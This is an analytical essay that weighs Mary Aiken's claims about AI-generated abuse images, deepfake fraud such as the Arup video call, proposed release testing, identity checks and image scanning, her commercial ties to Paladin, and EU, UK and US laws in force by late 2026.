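Aiken's boldest causal claim is that AI systems optimised for engagement "can drift toward increasingly extreme outputs". She sees this pattern in disaster imagery and simulated violence online, and fears it will produce ever more extreme synthetic abuse. But she conflates two kinds of system that work differently.

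A recommendation algorithm selects from material that people have already posted. It predicts which item a user will watch or click, shows it, and uses the response to adjust its next prediction. If extreme material holds attention, this loop can favour it even though nobody intended that. An image generator makes a new picture to match a prompt. Its developers train it on pictures and their descriptions, and it does not ordinarily change each time somebody looks at the result, so repeated requests for landscapes will not produce increasingly violent ones. For a generator to drift as Aiken describes, its developers would have to keep retraining it on whatever held users' attention.

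Even for recommendation algorithms, the evidence that users drift towards worse material is mixed. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok in the name of a 15-year-old girl. It found the algorithms still recommending material about suicide, self-harm and depression "at scale", according to Newswav's *Rising number of children viewing violent and degrading pornography online, commissioner says*. This is alarming, but it shows that the algorithms kept supplying similar material, not that the material got worse. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked what Americans watched. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among people who already held resentful views, and YouTube rarely recommended those channels to people who did not subscribe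 to them.

For image generators, the nearest thing to evidence of drift is the severity of the AI videos. The IWF placed 65 per cent of them in Category A, the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of the non-AI criminal videos it saw in 2025. But this compares two kinds of video in one year, and drift is a change over time. A simpler explanation is that offenders ask for extreme videos. According to the IWF's analysts, offenders on the dark web compete to make more lifelike and extreme scenes, and welcome each new tool that helps. An offender who runs an uncensored model on his own computer is not using a system that anyone has optimised for engagement.

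Engagement probably did matter in the Grok case, through its effect on users and the company. The generator was part of a social network, so each result encouraged more requests. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. On that account, a company has a commercial reason to permit more extreme output, and users copy what they see others do without consequences. This is a better version of Aiken's claim, and it doesn't assume any drift inside the model.

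### Synthetic images and real offending

Aiken also states as fact that synthetic abuse material "normalises and escalates harm", and says more cautiously that it may contribute to offending against real children. In the IWF's March announcement, Helen Rance of Britain's National Crime Agency made the stronger claim that such material "fuels and escalates offending", but she offered no data.

The most specific evidence comes from the Stop It Now helpline, where 91 per cent of callers who said they had accessed AI-generated images had also seen non-AI images of real children. That overlap makes it hard to believe that a large separate group looks only at synthetic images and would never seek out real ones. Young said that the number of people describing their own use of AI for this purpose had doubled in a year.

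The 91 per cent figure does not show whether callers viewed real images or AI images first. Many may have been viewing real images for years and added AI images when they became available. Callers are also unusual in having been worried enough to ring. The figure refers to looking at images, whereas Aiken's phrase "real-world offending" suggests abuse in person.

*Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined studies of men caught for online offences, mostly involving images of real children. About one in eight had an official record of an earlier contact offence, and in the smaller set of studies that asked the men, about half admitted one. Over follow-up periods of up to six years, only about 2 per cent were known to have committed a new contact offence, though undetected offences would raise that figure. The studies show a heavy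 overlap between online and contact offenders, but they don't show that the images caused the abuse.

To answer the causal question for AI, a study would have to follow people from before they first used synthetic material and allow for the opposite possibility, that some use it in place of real images. Until then, Aiken's "may contribute" is about right, and "escalates" is a guess. When the picture shows a real child, the case against the material does not depend on the answer, because that child is harmed whatever the viewer does next.

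### The economics of deception

In the UNICRI chapter, published in May 2026, Aiken turns from images that humiliate people to images and messages used to defraud them. She writes that generative AI "changes the economics of deception". Fraud has always exploited predictable habits of mind, and she links these habits to particular crimes. Deference to authority and a sense of urgency help criminals who pose as a company's senior executives by email. Criminals use scarcity to sell fake investments, for example by promising "exclusive access" to an offer about to close. Fake reviews make a cryptocurrency scheme look popular, and romance scammers feign common interests to build trust. Once victims have taken a small first step, their wish to be consistent leads them to continue.

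None of this needs AI, but according to Aiken, AI makes it easier and cheaper to do well. A criminal could once send a million identical emails cheaply or write one persuasive letter slowly. Now he can translate, personalise and rewrite each message with almost no effort or expense. Aiken's 2018 Wilson Center brief describes the same mechanism being used to influence votes. It is more plausible for fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few people to believe him.

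Aiken cites two sources on the scale of fraud, but as she presents them, neither separates scams that used AI from those that did not. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024 and recorded losses of $16.6 billion, 33 per cent more than in 2023. Aiken reads this as a sign of how well offenders are "weaponizing persuasion", but the total covers internet crime in general, and she lists data breaches among the largest categories of loss. In a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets, 57 per cent had encountered a scam in the past year and 23 per cent had lost money.

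The chapter also cites INTERPOL's finding that criminals trafficked people from more than 60 countries to work in scam centres, which complicates the idea that costs are near zero. Gangs probably wouldn't do this if software could already do the whole job. AI makes it cheaper to write messages and imitate faces, but somebody still has to manage the victim and move the money. Some of this labour may come from young people. In the European youth survey that Aiken helped to run, one in eight 16- to 19-year-olds reported money muling or laundering in the previous year, and one in eleven reported cyber fraud.

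### The Arup video call

Aiken's main example of AI fraud is the case of Arup, an engineering firm. In early 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office authorised transfers of almost HK$200 million (about US$25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Aiken describes this as a breach of "human perception" rather than of the company's systems.

She explains the employee's decision by conformity, the tendency to go along with a group out of a need to belong, win approval or avoid rejection. She writes that this need "dictated" that the target would follow the instructions of several senior colleagues. Authority also played a part, since the colleagues were senior, but she discusses deference to authority mainly in connection with fraudulent emails.

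A simpler possibility is that the employee believed the call was real. An employee whose job is to make payments, and who thinks the chief financial officer has ordered one, has reason enough to make it without a psychological need for approval. Conformity in the strict sense means going along with a group against one's own judgement. Showing it here would require evidence that the employee still had doubts during the call and suppressed them because everyone else seemed content.

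Hong Kong police told CNN, in the report that Aiken cites, that the employee first received a message in the name of the chief financial officer about a secret transaction, and suspected phishing. The doubts went away after a call, because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues. The claim of high rank was not enough by itself, which counts against authority as the whole explanation. The presence of a group may have helped, as Aiken says. But several familiar faces and voices were also good evidence, by the standards of early 2024, that the meeting was genuine, so the police account does not settle why the employee was persuaded.

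If conformity was decisive, one deepfaked executive should have worked much less well than several, even if the employee had been just as sure that the executive was real. A single convincing face might have been enough if false belief was decisive. One successful fraud is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but researchers could test them by varying the number and rank of the people on a staged call. Aiken's advice to confirm large payments through a separate channel would have helped in either case, because a phone call to the real executive corrects a false belief and also gets the employee away from the group.

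## The rules and technology Aiken calls for

In The Journal, Aiken points out that most governments are trying to stop people making sexual images of children with AI, yet they let companies release models that can produce such images. Her main proposal would close this gap by making safety by design compulsory for generative AI, so developers would have to assess and reduce a product's risks before releasing it.

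### Testing before release

Under such a rule, a developer would list the ways people might misuse a system and have testers try them, including tricks for getting around the model's refusals. Engineers call this red-teaming. If the testers obtained illegal or harmful output, the developer would have to fix the problem before releasing the system. Testing would continue after release.

A test like this would very probably have caught Grok's behaviour, because X users needed no tricks. Harder cases would depend on a threshold, which Aiken does not give. With enough attempts, someone can probably get an illegal picture from almost any capable image generator, so a rule that blocked release after one bad result would block nearly all of them. A workable rule would have to set how often testers may succeed, and after how much effort. It would also have to define "harmful", which covers far more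 than "illegal". Because making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, the law would have to permit testers to make them or accept indirect evidence.

Open models are a bigger problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall the thousands of copies people have made, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it to stop it refusing requests. Aiken mentions open models that users modify and pass on, but does not explain how release controls would apply to them. Testers could check a new open model before publication, including how easily retraining undoes its safeguards, but this would not affect models people have already downloaded.

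### Identity checks that rise with risk

Aiken rejects a universal real-name rule. She accepts that whistleblowers, political dissidents, people escaping abusive partners and people exploring their sexuality may need to hide who they are. Her position is softer than the one she took with Amann in 2021, although she still calls anonymity a modern feature of the internet. She proposes tiered identity assurance instead, but does not set out the tiers. Such a system might, for example, let people read a forum without identifying themselves, require proof of age to view pornography, and require a verified name to generate sexual images.

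The proposal combines an age check with an identity check. An age check can protect privacy well if a separate company looks at the user's document and tells the site only that the user is over 18. But the site still doesn't know who the user is, so the check does nothing about the lack of accountability that Aiken blames for abuse. An identity check makes the user traceable, so somebody has to keep a record linking the account to a person. Hackers can steal that record and governments can demand it.

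Aiken writes that existing products "can reduce anonymity without enabling mass surveillance". That is plausible if an outside company holds the record and police need a court order to see it, but the same system could also be used to trace whistleblowers. Identity checks would help most when police already have evidence of a crime and lack only the offender's name. They would do less to prevent abuse if, as the experiments on disinhibition suggest, anonymity is not its main cause.

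### Payments, online police and young offenders

The UNICRI chapter makes more practical proposals. Aiken wants companies to guard against fraud such as the Arup case by building pauses and independent confirmation into risky steps, mainly large payments and changes to who can access a system. The payment software would hold a large transfer, show a warning about that payment, and wait for a second person to confirm it through a separate channel.

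The payment pause is probably her strongest proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a deepfake. It works as well against a forged email as against a cloned voice, and will still work when the fakes improve. But it delays legitimate payments, and people who see the same warning every day learn to click through it, so she has good reason to ask for specific warnings. A pause will also help romance scam victims less, because they may confirm the payment gladly. The chapter has no figures on how much fraud such pauses prevent.

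Aiken also wants governments to fund what she and Amann called the Cyber Blue Line, after the "thin blue line" of police. Officers would be visible on mainstream platforms and in the online spaces that young people use. They would give advice, sort reports by urgency and respond quickly to the people who made them. She cites Estonia's web constables as an example but offers no evidence of their effect on crime. Offenders may also be abroad, where an officer's powers usually don't apply. The benefit to victims is clearer, because a teenager who finds a faked nude of herself in a class chat needs to be able to report it that evening.

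For young offenders, the chapter recommends expanding schemes like Britain's Cyber Choices, which explains the law to teenagers with technical skills and uses competitions and mentoring to steer them towards legal work. The recommendation is based on the European survey of 8,000 people aged 16 to 19 in nine countries. Aiken reports that 47.76 per cent admitted criminal behaviour online in the previous year. She puts their number at 3,808, which is 47.6 per cent of 8,000, so the percentage may come from a slightly smaller total.

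The figure is self-reported and combines acts of very different seriousness. If almost half of teenagers break the law online, many presumably stop as they get older, so a diversion scheme could look successful simply because its participants grew up. Aiken asks for researchers to follow participants over time, but they would also need to follow similar teenagers who did not take part.

### Safety Tech and the Cyacomb prototype

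Aiken argues that much of the necessary technology already exists, and that platforms will adopt it only when regulation, liability and purchasing rules give them a reason to. In The Journal, she lists four kinds of Safety Tech relevant to the Grok episode: age and identity checks, support for victims of intimate image abuse, tools that detect and remove illegal content, and tools that detect AI-generated material. Her main example is Cyacomb Safety, software that finds known child abuse images on encrypted messaging services.

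End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient can read it. The company carrying the message cannot inspect it, so any check has to happen on the device before encryption. Tools that do this compute a digital fingerprint of each picture a user attaches and compare it with a database of fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. According to the IWF's *Our role in the Safety Tech Challenge*, Cyacomb's tool could block a matching image before it entered the encrypted service.

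The British government paid for the prototype through the Safety Tech Challenge Fund, which gave five projects £85,000 each in its first round in 2021 and 2022. Aiken was an expert reviewer on the project. She calls the project successful and the software "game-changing", and says privacy concerns have held back its use. The IWF was Cyacomb's partner in the project, so it was not an independent judge. It tested the tool in a closed environment and wrote that it had potential but needed other measures alongside it.

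The government asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate all five prototypes independently, according to REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report*. In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues set out nine criteria, including effect on human rights, security, performance and fairness. They worked from project descriptions, progress reports and meetings with the suppliers, and did not aim to approve or reject any tool.

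In *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023), Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, praised the evaluators but noted that they had no access to the code and could not run tests, so they could not judge how well the tools worked. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) adds that none of the prototypes satisfied the nine criteria. Aiken's "successful" is fair if it means the team built a prototype that could match images. The evaluation did not establish that the tool works reliably at scale, or that it protects privacy as well as its makers say.

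The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports strong encryption, opposes all such scanning. To be useful to police, the software would have to run on everyone's device, with or without their consent. Whoever controlled the database could add other material, and researchers have shown how someone could secretly use the same method for facial recognition. Hackers would gain a new target on every phone. Small error rates also matter at this scale. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of a billion messages, people would have 100,000 false alerts to check.

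Aiken replies that society has to balance privacy, collective security and innovation, and that putting any one of them first weakens all three. This is a reason to weigh the trade-offs, but it does not address the technical objection that the same software could search for something else. A more specific defence is that matching known images produces fewer errors than trying to recognise new ones, and a tool that blocked matches without reporting anybody would not falsely accuse people to the police. Outside auditors could also check the database. The remaining risk is that a later government could change what the database contains.

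Cyacomb's tool also recognises only images already in the database, a limitation that matters more for AI. A new nudified photo would not be there, so the software could stop it circulating only after analysts had found it, not the first time someone sent it. Aiken's best example of working technology therefore deals with an older problem than the one her article is about.

### Aiken's post at Paladin

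Aiken has a commercial connection to the industry she recommends. She is chief scientist for Safety Tech at the investor Paladin Capital Group and sits on its Strategic Advisory Group. Paladin commissioned the industry report that her article cites, *The International State of Safety Tech 2025* (2025). The consultancy PUBLIC completed it with support from Aiken and another firm.

Aiken's author bios in The Journal and the UNICRI chapter list her university and police roles but not her post at Paladin. The chapter calls the study a Paladin report and the article calls it "our" report, so both partly disclose the connection. Paladin Capital Group's *ICYMI*, a notice promoting the article, gives her title in its headline, and The Journal should have given its readers the same information.

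The report's figures come from the industry itself. It puts investment in Safety Tech at $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $792 million in 2024, and counts 847 providers. Some of this growth may come from a wider definition. The sector used to mean products that make people safer online, but Paladin Capital Group now includes AI safety and security, and says this category attracted more than $927 million. If all of that money dates from 2025, less than $200 million went to everything else. Jobs at existing firms grew by only 2 per cent.

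Compulsory testing, identity checks and image scanning would create customers for the kind of company that Paladin backs. Cyacomb's chief executive, Stevenson, said in *Safety Tech Challenge Fund* that there "isn't yet a market" and expected the real opportunity to come with regulation. PUBLIC, which wrote Paladin's report, had delivered the government fund that paid for Cyacomb's prototype. Independent evaluation is especially important in such a small sector.

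None of this shows that Aiken's arguments are wrong, or that she holds her views because of the post. She was warning about online harm in 2016, and someone who believes in a technology may go to work with its investors for that reason. The interest also has little bearing on her proposals for police units or a second signature on a payment. It matters most where she says that the products already work, because readers have to rely partly on her judgement, and Paladin gains if they accept it.

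### Education and the Cork trial

Aiken argues that awareness campaigns are not enough, and that prevention has to change the environments in which people make decisions. Psychologists at University College Cork have tested the effect of a free online exercise called *Deepfake/Real Harms*. It takes about ten minutes and uses three short stories to build empathy with victims. It also challenges common myths, such as the belief that a fake image does no harm if viewers know it is fake.

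The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran three experiments with 1,628 people in total, including groups with high rates of deepfake abuse. *Deepfake/Real Harms* reports that the exercise reduced belief in the myths and "partly reduced" intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The effect on intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between one week and one month later. University College Cork's announcement, *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), gives a total of more than 2,000 participants.

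This is better evidence than Aiken offers for most of her proposals, but it only measures what people say they intend to do. Participants who have just read about a victim may also guess which answer the researchers hope for, although that is a less likely explanation for an effect that lasts a month. According to University College Cork's *Our Intervention*, the team has so far tested only adults and university students, and plans a trial in secondary schools.

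Unlike release controls, education can also prevent deepfakes made with open models, because it can change whether people want to make them. It will do little to stop someone who already understands the harm and wants to hurt the victim. The Cork researchers present the exercise as an addition to regulation, so their results give more reason to question Aiken's emphasis than her proposals.

### Shared standards, as in aviation and shipping

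Aiken compares cyberspace to airspace and international waters, which everyone uses and no state can govern alone. Airlines and shipping companies must hold licences, meet common standards, report incidents and answer to regulators who cooperate across borders. A similar approach to AI would mean minimum safety standards that many countries accept, and a shared system in which one regulator could warn the others before harmful images spread.

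The comparison with aviation fits large companies better than AI in general. Airliners are expensive and easy to see, and they have to land somewhere. But anyone with a suitable computer can copy an image model and run it at home, or host a nudification site in a country that ignores the standards. Critics of regulation often object that no single regulator controls a tool that thousands of people can run. Aiken treats this as an argument for global rules, but those rules would be weakest in the country least willing to enforce them. She acknowledges that US free-speech law limits what the country can agree to.

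Decentralised tools still depend on some large companies to reach a mass audience. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent nudification tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Such pressure could deter casual users, as charging for Grok's images seems to have done.

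### Laws in force and proposed by December 2026

The closest match to Aiken's release rule is in the EU's AI Act. The Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make CSAM or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

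The EU ban is narrower than Aiken's proposal, which would also cover other harmful output, and it relies on fines instead of approval before each release. The resemblance is not evidence that she influenced the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish MEP Michael McNamara with leading the push for it.

Enforcement has started slowly. Researchers working for Green MEPs found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU reports. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The only site that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law, which fits Aiken's complaint that accountability stops at borders. One afternoon is too soon to judge the ban, but researchers can use the October figures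 as a baseline. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 MEPs had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

Ireland plays a large part in enforcing the ban because Meta and Google have their European headquarters there. Its AI Office was five months old when the ban began, and in July the government had introduced a bill to set up the country's regulatory framework (Anglo Celt, *Government introduces AI Bill*, 2026). Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime. In October the Labour Party proposed prison sentences of up to seven years for the heads of platforms that allow AI sexual abuse images (Burne, *Labour Bill seeks to criminalise social media bosses*, 2026). Aiken asks for stronger liability but does not call for prison.

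In 2025, England and Wales made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, as Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*. New offences also cover tools for making such images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences. An offence aimed at nudification tools may not cover a general image generator such as Grok, and Aiken's testing rule would add most for generators of that kind.

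Britain has also gone furthest towards the detection technology she recommends. Pornography sites must now check for known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints, according to IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* (2026). The government also plans to require protections on devices and platforms that stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). That plan may revive the dispute over scanning on people's phones.

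Laws on online identity mostly require users to prove their age but not their name. Paladin Capital Group lists Britain, the EU, Australia and more than 20 American states among the places that require some form of age check. Britain's planned age limit for romantic chatbots would add another such requirement.

The main US federal law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It does not stop a company from releasing a model that can make the images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined what happened after the Act and the closure of the MrDeepFakes forum. The researchers tracked three other sites and estimated how much sexual deepfake material people would have shared there without the two events. Actual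 sharing was at or above the estimate on all three.

The study supports Aiken's claim that users move when one outlet closes. It provides less evidence on whether the total fell, because MrDeepFakes users might be expected to go to the three sites, and a rise there could be smaller than the loss from the forum. The study also appeared in February 2026, three months before the Act's deadline for platforms to set up a removal process.
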